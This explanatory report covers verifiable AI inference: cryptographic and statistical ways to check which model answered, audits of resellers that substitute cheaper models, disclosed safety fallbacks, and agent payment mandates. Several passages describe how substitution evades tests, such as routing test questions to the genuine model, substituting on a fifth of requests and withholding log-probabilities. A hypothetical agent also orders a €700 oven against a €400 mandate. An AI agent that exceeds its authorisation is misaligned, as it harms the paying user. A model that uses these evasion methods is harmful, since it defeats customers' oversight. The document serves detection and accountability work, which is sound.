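# Verifiable AI inference for end users: checking which model answered and what an agent was permitted to do

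## What a customer wants to check, and the tools for checking it

Verifiable inference is a set of methods that let customers of an AI service check which model produced a reply without relying on the company's word. (Inference means running a trained model on an input.) A related set of methods covers AI agents, which are programs in which a model takes actions such as sending email or paying for goods. These methods provide evidence of what the user allowed the agent to do. Most customers have neither set of methods today. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes the usual exchange, in which the client sends a model's name and receives text without proof that the named model wrote it.

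Suppose a person asks a shopping assistant which dishwasher will fit a gap 45 centimetres wide, then tells it to order the one it recommends for no more than €400. The app's settings page names a well-known model, but the buyer may later want to know which model wrote the recommendation, since a weaker one is more likely to get the measurements wrong. The shop and the bank may also need to know what the agent had permission to do when it placed the order. The buyer knows this, but they have to take it on trust. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open scheme for purchases by agents, was motivated by two questions: how anyone can verify that a user authorised an agent to make a particular purchase, and whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant or the card issuer is accountable if the purchase turns out wrong.

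### The parties between the user and the model

The buyer's question may pass through several companies on its way to a model, and the order goes on to one more. Each can misreport something different:

| Party | Its part in the example | What it could misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Builds the shopping assistant and writes its instructions | The model it pays for; the limits it passed to the agent; what the buyer approved |
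| Reseller | Sells access to many companies' models through one account | Where it forwarded the request; whether it changed the wording; how much text to bill |
| Router's owner | Runs software that selects a model for each request | Which model the router selected |
| Provider | Runs the model and returns the reply | The model, its precision, any hidden instructions; whether the reply is new |
| Machine owner | Rents computers to the provider | What software was running; whether anyone read or altered its memory |
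| Shop | Sells the dishwasher | Price, stock, dimensions; what the agent ordered |

One company can fill several of these places, and a router may sit with the operator, the reseller or the provider.

Resellers are the least familiar of these parties and have a great deal of power. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 resellers, which it calls relays, and points out that encryption does not stop a reseller from reading or changing requests, because it protects each connection separately and the reseller decrypts the request before forwarding it. The reseller can then rewrite the instructions, choose another model, edit the answer, and report any model name and token count. (Tokens are the word fragments in which services measure and bill text.) When a request passes through several resellers, a faulty reply may show that something went wrong without showing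 where. Some changes are ordinary business, such as converting formats, reusing stored replies, or falling back to a second model on terms the customer accepted.

The obvious motive for misreporting which model answered is to save money. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a provider could save memory and computing time by serving a smaller or compressed model at the larger one's price. They also describe a provider that moves requests to a less busy variant when the named model is overloaded, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. A configuration error could also send requests to the wrong model. In all these cases, the customer sees a reply under the name of the model they asked for.

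Companies also move requests between models for safety reasons, and they disclose that they do this. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* tells developers that classifiers, which screen for prohibited subjects, can make its current Claude models decline a request, and that sending the request to another Claude model will usually get an answer. Anthropic has also described an automatic re-route from its Fable 5 model to the less capable Opus 5 for biology questions. Its own apps label the reply with the model that answered, but according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, its programming tool recorded such switches in a separate log and not in the answer text. OpenAI (2025) describes a router that sends sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to models it considers better suited.

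Disclosure of this kind helps an honest provider's customers, but they still have to trust the provider. Asking the model directly adds little, even though ChatGPT names the active model when a user asks, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025), because what a model says about itself is easy to change. When Cai and colleagues told three models from other developers that they were Meta's LLaMA, questions about identity became a much less accurate way to tell which model was answering.

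### What "the same model" can mean

In the narrowest sense, a model is its weights, the file of numbers that training produced. Providers often serve a quantized copy, in which each number takes up fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8. The copy is a different file and may perform slightly differently. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 78.2% on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU and its 8-bit copy scored 77.8%, a difference few customers would notice. Quantizing the 8-billion-weight version had a larger effect on a set of mathematics problems, lowering its score from 20.4% to 15.2%.

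A reply depends on the system prompt and sampling settings as well as the model's weights. The system prompt is a block of standing instructions that operators and providers place ahead of the user's words. Sampling settings govern how the software draws each token from the probabilities the model computes; the best known, temperature, controls how often it draws an unlikely one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) warns that changing the system prompt or settings can shift replies substantially even when the model stays the same, so a test may report a substitution that never happened. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, lists other ways a provider can cut costs without changing the model name: allowing less hidden reasoning, dropping a conversation's earlier turns, or returning a stored answer to a similar question.

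A product name is even less specific. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, the name covered several models, including gpt-5-main, gpt-5-main-mini and gpt-5-thinking, so a reply from any of these three could truthfully be called a GPT-5 reply. Fortune (2025) reported that a router inside ChatGPT switched between the models.

The meaning that matters depends on the customer. The dishwasher buyer presumably would not mind an 8-bit copy that answers equally well. A researcher who wants others to reproduce a result needs the exact weights and settings. A hospital that approved one version after safety tests has reason to worry about any change. Cai and colleagues caution that quantization or fine-tuning (further training on new data) might unintentionally affect a model's safety.

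A check has to fix one of these meanings, because they give different verdicts on the same service. Comparing weights files would reject the 8-bit copy and miss a rewritten system prompt. Cai and colleagues define an honest provider by behaviour instead:

$$P_{actual}(y \mid x) = P_{spec}(y \mid x)$$

for every prompt $x$ that the customer might send. The left side is the probability that the service returns reply $y$, and the right side is the probability that the advertised model would. A raised temperature fails this test. A different weights file with identical behaviour passes it. Song's definition takes in more than either: the provider commits in advance to the weights, the number format, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule together, and the check allows departures only within a published tolerance.

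Kind (2025), in *What Does Verifiable Inference Get You?*, offers a compact way to keep the possible faults apart. Kind writes one use of a model as $O = M_P(I)$, where model $M$, running with parameters $P$ on input $I$, gives output $O$. Each letter needs its own assurance:

- Input integrity: the model received the text that the customer sent. A reseller that slips in "prefer the house brand" violates this.
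- Parameter integrity: the model ran with the settings that the customer sent, temperature included.
- Model integrity: the model that ran is the one that the customer requested.
- Output integrity: the customer received what the model produced, with no product name swapped along the way.

Strict input integrity rules out any system prompt that the provider adds, but providers routinely add them. A customer may have to settle for knowing that the added prompt has not changed since an agreed date. The formula also doesn't cover billing or privacy. Wu and colleagues note that a reseller can store a conversation and still return correct answers.

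### The tools

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or text. The hash function SHA-256 turns any input, from one word to a 140-gigabyte weights file, into 64 hexadecimal digits. The same input always gives the same digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share them. The hash of the reply "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Two people can therefore confirm that they have the same reply, or the same weights, by comparing 64 characters.

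A digital signature ties a text to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. To sign the reply above, a provider writes a short statement containing the model's name, the hash of the question and the hash of "hello", then runs a signing algorithm on the statement with its private key. Anyone can check the result with the public key. If a reseller changes the reply to "Hello", its hash no longer matches the one in the statement. If the reseller also changes the hash in the statement, the signature check fails. *Digital Signatures*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, says a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* adds that the recipient can show the signature to a third party as evidence, and that the signer cannot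 easily disown it.

A nonce is a random value that the checker generates for a single use. Without it, a provider could answer today's query about its machine with a valid signed statement from last month. *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes how a nonce prevents this. The checker sends an unpredictable nonce and the other side includes it in what it signs, so the checker knows the statement was signed after the nonce was created. The facts in the statement may still be older, because a machine can measure its software at start-up and sign the measurement weeks later.

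A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-isolated area of a computer whose memory the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter, as they could on an ordinary server. Cai and colleagues note that NVIDIA has built TEEs into recent generations of its AI chips, so a model can run inside one. The customer then relies less on the provider's honesty and more on the hardware manufacturer's integrity.

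Attestation lets an outsider learn what software the machine loaded into a TEE. In a typical design, the hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the hash with a protected key. Birkholz and colleagues name three roles: the attester, which is the machine; a verifier, who compares the signed evidence with reference values for the expected software; and a relying party, such as the dishwasher buyer's app, which acts on the verifier's result. Anyone who extracts the key can forge the evidence. The result also covers only what the hardware measured, so a hash of the server program without the weights does not show which model ran. *RFC 9943*, an IETF standard by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, records two official definitions of "attestation", one for signed hardware measurements and a wider one for any formal statement that something has met specified requirements. A company's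 signed assurance could meet the wider definition without special hardware.

A transparency log is a public list that grows only at the end, and outsiders can detect any later deletion or alteration. A provider might register the hash of every model version it serves, and could not later claim to have registered a different one. In *RFC 9943* (Birkholz and colleagues), the log's operator returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the entry is in the list. (Other designs use "receipt" for a signed record of any single event, such as a reply or a payment.) Auditors can compare copies of the log to catch an operator that shows different lists to different people. *RFC 9943* acknowledges that a log "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers". They can still register false information, but the log preserves it as evidence against them.

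### A signature shows who said something

The provider that signed "hello" could have run a small model, written the large model's name in the statement, and signed it. Both hashes would match and the signature would be valid, but the statement would be false. W3C's *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a web standard for signed claims, warns that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". Song raises a stronger form of this objection for AI services, where a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. The blogger vrypan sketches a certificate for an AI code review, with a model name, input and output hashes, a time and a signature, and says it proves only what the signing authority attests.

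A signed claim that rests only on the signer's word is self-asserted. The provider's signature still means that the buyer no longer has to trust the operator or the reseller about the signed fields, and if the provider lied, the signature is proof of what it claimed. Checking whether the claim is true takes other evidence, which can come from the behaviour of the replies, a repetition of the computation, a mathematical proof or the hardware.

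### One reply or the whole service, permission or performance

Evidence about a service in general may settle nothing about a particular reply. Cai and colleagues consider a provider that sends each request to the advertised model with probability $p$ and to a cheaper one otherwise, so that customers see the mixture

$$P_{mixed}(y \mid x) = p\,P_{spec}(y \mid x) + (1-p)\,P_{alt}(y \mid x).$$

At $p = 0.9$, about a hundred replies in a thousand come from the cheaper model. A good enough test could detect the mixture but not show whether the dishwasher buyer's reply was one of the hundred. The provider might also recognise test questions and send those to the genuine model. A sound proof for one reply gives no assurance about the next. A company choosing a supplier mostly wants to know about the service as a whole, while someone disputing one purchase wants to know about one reply.

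The two kinds of evidence also differ in who can collect them. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) contrasts audits that a client can run alone on the returned text with schemes in which the provider must publish commitments, share random seeds or use trusted hardware. Strong evidence about a single reply generally requires the provider's participation.

To check a purchase, the customer has to compare what the user allowed with what the agent did. Under AP2, an Intent Mandate is a signed record of the conditions on which an agent may buy in the user's absence, and a Cart Mandate records the user's approval of exact items at an exact price. Suppose the buyer signs a mandate for one dishwasher at up to €400 and the agent orders a €700 oven. The mandate is still valid, and together with a trustworthy record of the order, it proves that the agent overstepped. The shop or the operator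 will probably write that record, and either may have an interest in what it contains.

Stating a limit does not enforce it either. In their first round of tests, Wu and colleagues switched tools off in their requests, but four of the 20 resellers still returned tool calls, which are instructions for the client's software to carry out an action. None did so in the second round. The researchers did not execute the calls, but an application that ran every call it received would have.

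Evidence about the model does not settle any of this, because both the named model and a cheap substitute can either overspend or stay within the limit. Song also says that a proof of inference does not cover whether the results from outside tools are true. If the shop's website gives the wrong width for the dishwasher, the buyer can have a valid proof of which model read it and still end up with a dishwasher that does not fit.

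## Recorded cases of one model answering in place of another

Evidence of model substitution in real services comes partly from outsiders who test resellers and partly from developers who explain how they route requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, ran the most detailed of the reseller tests, reported in *Real Money, Fake Models*. They studied what they call shadow APIs, which are services that resell access to well-known models, often in places where the developers do not sell it, and claim to return the same output as the developer's own service. (An API is the interface through which a program sends requests to a model.)

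### An audit of three resellers

To find services that people use, the researchers started with the 2,113 papers with public code accepted at two 2024 conferences, ICLR and ACL. In that code they found 92 projects that used a model through an API, 21 of them through at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' web addresses, which led to more papers and more resellers, and continued until they found no new addresses. They ended with 17 services, which appeared in the code of 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

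The researchers tested three of these services, called A, E and H in the paper. They chose them because they were popular and each sold all eight models the researchers wanted to compare: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini-2.0-flash, Gemini-2.5-flash and Gemini-2.5-pro, and DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. With one endpoint per model on each service, there were 24 endpoints. Service E openly sold some versions as degraded or reverse-engineered, so the researchers bought the ones it labelled official. Between September and December 2025, they put the same questions to each endpoint and to the developer's own service, and averaged the results of three runs.

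Accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA) fell by an average of 9.81 percentage points at A, 6.46 at H and 2.64 at E. Some drops were much larger. At A, Gemini-2.5-pro lost 40 points on the mathematics and DeepSeek-Reasoner lost 38.89.

The largest gap was on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam. Google's official Gemini-2.5-flash service answered 83.82% correctly, and each of the three resellers answered about 37% correctly. In one question, a patient in active labour with major bleeding asks to move to another hospital. The official service gave the right answer in all three runs, and every reseller gave the same wrong answer in all three. On a set of legal questions, the resellers' Gemini-2.5-flash scored 40 to 43 points lower than Google's.

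Low scores do not show which model was answering, so Zhang and colleagues also used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap. It sends a fixed set of questions and looks for the closest match to the answers among 60 reference models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one that the service named. At three more (12.5%), the name matched but the answers lay over 25% further from the reference than the official service's answers did. The 11 mismatches were:

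| Model the service named | Closest match | Service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek-V3 | A |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | A, E |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | H |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | A |

Some of these cases are much stronger evidence than others. The DeepSeek-Reasoner cases are persuasive because DeepSeek-Chat is the version that answers without extended reasoning, and missing reasoning would be expected to cause a large loss on competition mathematics. The case of the GPT-4o-mini endpoint at H is also persuasive. The researchers tested the suspected substitute, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, by itself. It scored 42.93% on the science questions, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%, but only 3.33% on the mathematics,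 against 14.44%. H's endpoint also did badly on the mathematics. A customer who had tried it only on science questions could easily have missed the switch.

The results for GPT-5 at A and E are harder to interpret. GLM-4-9B has only nine billion weights, yet these endpoints scored just 2.22 to 7.78 points below the official GPT-5 on the mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the original on standard tests, but this seems implausible for such a small model on such hard problems. LLMmap can identify only the models it has on file, and the answers were not very close to GLM-4-9B either, with a distance of 20.9 at A and 23.5 at E, compared with 13.1 between the official GPT-5 and its own reference. The endpoints may have been serving some third model, or GPT-5 with an added prompt.

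In another four mismatches, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same developer. A reseller trying to save money has no reason to supply GPT-5 to someone who asked for GPT-5-mini, so these could be fingerprinting errors or careless routing. Zhang and colleagues see a motive in one of the four, where A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini-2.0-flash and would still have made a profit even if it was supplying the newer model.

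Fingerprinting errors probably do not account for most of the 11. The researchers set up six endpoints of their own, three honest and three with a known substitute behind them. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce about one false alarm. The main weakness of this test is that all six endpoints served models LLMmap had on file, while a real reseller might serve one it does not. A statistical comparison of the resellers' answers with the official ones also found a difference in 40 of 66 cases.

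The audit's most striking result, the collapse on the medical questions, may not have involved substitution. LLMmap correctly identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash at all three resellers. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. In Kind's terms, that would be a failure of parameter integrity, not model integrity. The three scores were within one percentage point of each other, which suggests a common cause such as a shared supplier or default setting, but the researchers could not establish one.

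The audit also does not show that any of the 187 papers is wrong. The researchers did not rerun the papers' experiments, and a reseller that failed the audit in late 2025 may have served the right model a year earlier. The papers' authors would struggle to find out now which model they were served, because all 17 services often changed suppliers without telling customers much about it, and four have since closed. Zhang and colleagues have been notifying the authors and do not allege misconduct.

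### A reseller's own measurement

A much larger sample produced far fewer signs of substitution. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) covers 171 reseller endpoints, which the company probed 625 times between 12 and 25 April 2026. Ten endpoints (about 6%) gave at least one sign of a different model. Two of the 149 endpoints with enough data (about 1%) met a stricter rule that required repeated signs.

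BazaarLink's *llm-api.net relay probe report* discloses that the company sells model access itself. A finding that resale is mostly honest helps any reseller, but BazaarLink also benefits if customers distrust its competitors, so it's not obvious which way its commercial interest would bias the result. The company publishes its detection software, which lets others inspect the method. The brief does not name the endpoints, so readers cannot repeat the measurements from it alone.

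Both results could be accurate. Zhang and colleagues' 24 endpoints belong to only three businesses, and one bad supplier can affect several endpoints at once. Replacing one of those businesses with a more careful reseller could have changed the overall rate a great deal. The two groups also worked months apart, in a market where suppliers change constantly.

The studies also differ in what they count as a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues counted a failure whenever the closest match was not the named model, even if it was a sibling of that model. BazaarLink combined several kinds of evidence before classifying an endpoint, which should produce fewer false alarms but more missed substitutions. Its *AI API Relay Integrity Test* describes a procedure that compares the answers with the claimed model before trying other families. If the April study used this procedure, it may have favored the named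 model in close cases.

Requiring repeated signs of substitution makes detection much less likely when each endpoint is tested only a few times. BazaarLink averaged fewer than four probe runs per endpoint. Suppose a reseller substitutes models only some of the time, and each run has a one-in-five chance of catching it. Four runs would catch it at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%$, but a rule that required two detections would catch it only about 18% of the time. The 1% figure is therefore best read as the share of endpoints that substituted persistently and detectably, and it provides little evidence about occasional substitution.

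### ChatGPT's routers

The router that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025 sent questions that needed more thought to a reasoning model, and the "GPT-5" label did not show which variant had answered. A more contentious kind of routing followed in late September, when people who had chosen a particular model, often the older GPT-4o, found that some of their messages were going to a different one. The Decoder reported that users had identified a variant called "gpt-5-chat-safety". One of them, lex-au, reports in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* that telemetry data showed the switch, though this is one user's own investigation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that OpenAI was testing a safety router. In the statement, which Willison reproduces, Turley says that the system may switch temporarily to a reasoning model or a version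 of GPT-5 when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that the switch is made message by message.

OpenAI had a serious reason for doing this. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT* describes incidents in which ChatGPT models validated users' delusions, and a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenager who died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. It also reports that OpenAI considered GPT-5-thinking its best-equipped model for such conversations. Such a safeguard would do little good if it applied only to people who asked for it.

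Subscribers objected that they were paying for a choice of model and not getting it. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one subscriber's complaint about "silent overrides" and a model picker that had become "UI theater". TechRadar found that users could not turn the routing off and that ChatGPT did not make clear when it had switched models. According to The Decoder, users would find out only by asking the model.

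OpenAI could have addressed the complaint about notice separately from the complaint about choice by routing the same messages and printing the model's name beside each reply. This would not have weakened the safeguard much, although a visible notice might itself upset someone in distress.

A label naming the model would need a version number to reveal some updates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for example, reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October after work with mental health experts that reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

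### Safety fallbacks in 2026

In 2026, developers also began to reroute requests that might help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. OpenAI describes this as a precaution, taken without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, automated monitors send suspicious requests to the less capable GPT-5.2.

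API logs record which model responded. When that page was written, however, only a test version of the command-line tool showed users the notice, and OpenAI expected to add it to its other programs within days. Some users may therefore have had requests rerouted before their software could show the notice.

OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors sometimes flag legitimate work. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, points to dozens of reports of this from programmers, and says that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all requests from an account. The programmer would then get GPT-5.2 even for requests unrelated to security, until they verified their identity or OpenAI lifted the restriction. OpenAI said it planned to switch to checking individual requests in most cases.

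Anthropic's arrangements depend on the model and the subject. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* covers the Opus models, and a companion page from Anthropic covers the Fable models:

| Model the user chose | Subject that triggers the switch | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Biology, chemistry, life sciences | Opus 5 |
| Fable 5 or 5.1 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
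| Opus 5 or 5.5 | Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Higher-risk biology | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Developing advanced language models | Opus 5 |

Switching is on by default in Anthropic's apps. When a switch happens, the user sees a notice as well as the label on the reply, and the app stays on the less capable model until the user changes back. If the user turns switching off, the conversation pauses instead. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

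On the API the default is the other way round. A flagged request returns a refusal unless the developer has asked for a fallback. If they have, the response names the model that produced it and marks the point at which one model took over from another. Anthropic documents some cases that could mislead a careless program:

- When a classifier stops a reply midway and the program is receiving text as the model writes it, the second model continues from the first model's partial text. Two models have then written one reply, and the opening message still names the one that the developer asked for.
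- For about an hour after a fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the second model. Those replies name the right model but have no handoff marker, because nothing was handed over on that turn.

A program that recorded only the opening message, or only looked for handoff markers, would sometimes log the wrong model even though Anthropic had disclosed the right one.

Fallbacks also complicate published test scores. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, documents an option in its testing software that sends questions refused by Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. A score obtained "with fallback" therefore reflects both models. Without the fallback, refused questions go unanswered, which can make Fable 5 look less able than it is. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, evaluators who used Anthropic's programming tool had to search its logs to separate the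 two models' answers.

All these labels are still self-asserted claims, and a reseller can change them before the customer sees them.

### Why the model's own answer is poor evidence

ChatGPT may well name the active model correctly when asked, as Turley said it would, because OpenAI can put the right name in the system prompt. A model generally cannot inspect its own weights file, so it answers from its instructions or from patterns in its training data, which contains a lot of text about other companies' models.

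In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied 27 models and found that seven misidentified themselves. They also collected earlier examples, in which Google's Gemini-Pro claimed in Chinese to be Baidu's Wenxin and GPT-4 called itself GPT-3 through the API. The researchers then compared the models' outputs to check whether those that misidentified themselves were copies. Their outputs differed from those of other models, and the researchers concluded that the false names were hallucinations. A model giving the wrong name is therefore not proof that the service substituted another model.

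Newer models are better at identifying themselves, but perhaps not in the way a customer needs. In a test reported in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials, but never their exact model names. A Fable 5 customer who gets the answer "Claude" cannot tell from it whether Opus 4.8 wrote the reply.

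Krishna and Jain (2026), in *STEMMA*, expected models to handle direct questions about their identity adequately, so they hid the question in stories, puzzles and images and followed up when a model was evasive. Across 16 models, the share of conversations in which a model directly claimed a false identity ranged from 0% to 82%. The share fell from 74% to 14% between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so developers can apparently train much of the confusion away. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, a reseller, and judged each answer against the name under which OpenRouter sold the model, so their results depend on OpenRouter having supplied the models it named.

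A model that gives the name of the advertised model may still be a substitute, because a dishonest provider can tell it which name to give, as Cai and colleagues did in their LLaMA test.

### How often it happens

Field cases show that one model sometimes answers in place of another. OpenAI and Anthropic say this happens in their own services, and the DeepSeek-Reasoner results are hard to explain otherwise. These cases do not establish how common substitution is across the market. Zhang and colleagues found their 17 services through academic code and acknowledge that the sample may not be representative. Counting endpoints also gives a reseller with ten customers the same weight as one with a million. Some substitution will escape any count, because a close enough imitation could pass both of the audit's identity tests, and BazaarLink warns that resellers may treat test traffic differently.

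A usable estimate of how often resellers substitute models across the market would need a random sample of resellers, weighted by traffic, and repeated tests with known error rates. Neither study comes close to this, so neither 46% nor 6% is a reliable estimate of the chance that a given reply came from the wrong model. Customers who depend on a particular endpoint are better off testing that endpoint. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing before use and then mixing in a few test questions every day or every few thousand requests, because a reseller may change suppliers within days of passing a test.

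## Statistical tests on a service's replies

A customer can test an endpoint by sending it questions and comparing its replies with those of a reference model, a copy of the named model that the customer knows to be authentic. Word-for-word comparison fails because services normally pick each token at random, so the same model words its answer differently each time. Removing the randomness doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B with the software set to always pick the most likely token, sending 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies. The outputs never matched exactly, which they attribute to numerical variation between machines and differences in the providers' software.

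The tests therefore compare how often different replies occur. The hypothesis is that the reference model's distribution of replies, $P$, equals the service's, $Q$, for every prompt the tester has chosen, which is how Cai and colleagues define an honest provider. The tester measures how far apart the two sets of replies are, then calculates the p-value, which is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if the hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a limit set in advance, usually 5%, the tester rejects the hypothesis and flags the service.

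A test can flag an honest service (a false alarm) or pass one that substitutes another model (a miss). The p-value threshold sets the false-alarm rate. The test's power, its chance of catching a real difference, depends on how much the substitute differs from the named model and how many replies the tester collects.

A single rejection is a good reason to test an endpoint again but not to accuse its provider, because even a 5% false-alarm rate can make many rejections wrong. Suppose 10 endpoints in 100 substitute models, and a test has 77% power and a 5% false-alarm rate. It will flag about eight of the 10 and four or five of the 90 honest ones, so more than a third of the endpoints it flags will be honest. A customer who tests an honest endpoint every day for a month has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm.

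### Comparing two sets of replies

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this idea into an audit that needs few replies. In their main experiments, they asked for continuations of up to 50 tokens for 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, and collected an average of 10 replies per passage from both the service and the reference model.

Their test needs a score for how similar two replies are, known as a kernel. They count the positions at which both replies have the same token, so "the cat sat" and "the dog sat" score two. Replies to different prompts score zero. From these scores they estimate a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

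$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')]+\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\;y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

$k$ is the similarity score and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs of replies. The formula adds the average similarity among the reference model's replies to the average similarity among the service's replies, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two sets. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

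Suppose the reference model answers a question with just "yes" 80% of the time and just "no" otherwise, while the service gives each answer 50% of the time. Two reference replies agree with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$, two service replies with probability 0.5, and one reply from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is $0.68 + 0.5 - 2(0.5) = 0.18$.

With a limited number of replies, even two samples from the same model will give an estimate slightly different from zero. A permutation procedure shows how large a difference to expect by chance:

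1. Put the 250 reference replies and the 250 service replies in one pool.
2. Shuffle the pool, split it into two new sets of 250, and compute the distance between them.
3. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times.
4. Count how many shuffled distances are at least as large as the original one. If there are 12, the p-value is 1.2%.

This works because, if both sets of replies come from the same model, the labels "reference" and "service" are arbitrary and shuffling them should make no difference. For most of their results, Gao and colleagues drew new pairs of sets from the reference model instead of shuffling, but they report that shuffling gives the same trends.

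Counting matches by position makes the test efficient, but it cannot distinguish models that use the same words equally often at each position and combine them differently. For example, it could never tell a model that says "red car" half the time and "blue bus" half the time from one that splits its replies evenly between "red bus" and "blue car". Real substitutes rarely differ only in this way, and Gao and colleagues found that this kernel usually needed fewer replies than kernels that can detect such differences.

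Across quantized and watermarked copies, the test had a median power of 77.4%. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the wording that lets someone recognise the text later.) The median conceals a wide spread:

| Model | Chance of detecting a 4-bit copy | Chance of detecting an 8-bit copy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% |
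| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% |

The test flagged the 8-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B 6% of the time, barely above its false-alarm rate of about 5%. It was much better at detecting swaps to a different model, missing only some within the Llama family, where it distinguished Llama-3.1 8B from Llama-3.1 70B 75% of the time.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies offered four Llama models. They used a stricter 1% limit and flagged an endpoint only if its replies differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a common 16-bit version. The test flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost under a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. The replies from one of them differed from those of the real Llama-3 8B about as much as the replies from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

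These results do not show that 11 endpoints served other models. The Perplexity samples were less varied than the reference model's, which a different sampling setting could also cause. Nor does a pass show that an endpoint served the unmodified model, since none of Together AI's endpoints failed even though the company had disclosed that it quantized models. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that he did the work in his Stanford role and that no provider saw the results before publication. The endpoints are now two years old, so the results have little bearing on what these companies serve today.

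### Subtle and partial substitutions

Cai and colleagues compared this test with other methods in 2025, assuming that the provider was trying to avoid detection. The other methods also struggled with quantized copies. The researchers trained text classifiers, programs that learn to recognise a model's style, to tell four models from their 8-bit versions. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, although earlier researchers had used similar classifiers to tell entirely different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Exam scores were no more useful. The 8-bit copy of Llama-3-70B scored higher than the original on graduate-level science questions (33.2% against 29.6%).

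The MMD test was poor at detecting a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests. When an 8-bit copy wrote 20% of the replies, the test's detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. A provider could therefore have used the cheaper copy for one request in five without being more likely to fail the test than an honest provider.

The best evidence in the comparison came from log-probabilities, which some services return and which measure how likely each token was under the model. They are sensitive enough to reveal quantization if the customer has the model's weights and can compute the same numbers. But the provider decides whether to return them. In March 2025, OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely tokens at each position and Anthropic returned none. A provider that wanted to hide a substitution could stop returning them, so later researchers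 have mostly tried to get more information from the text of the replies.

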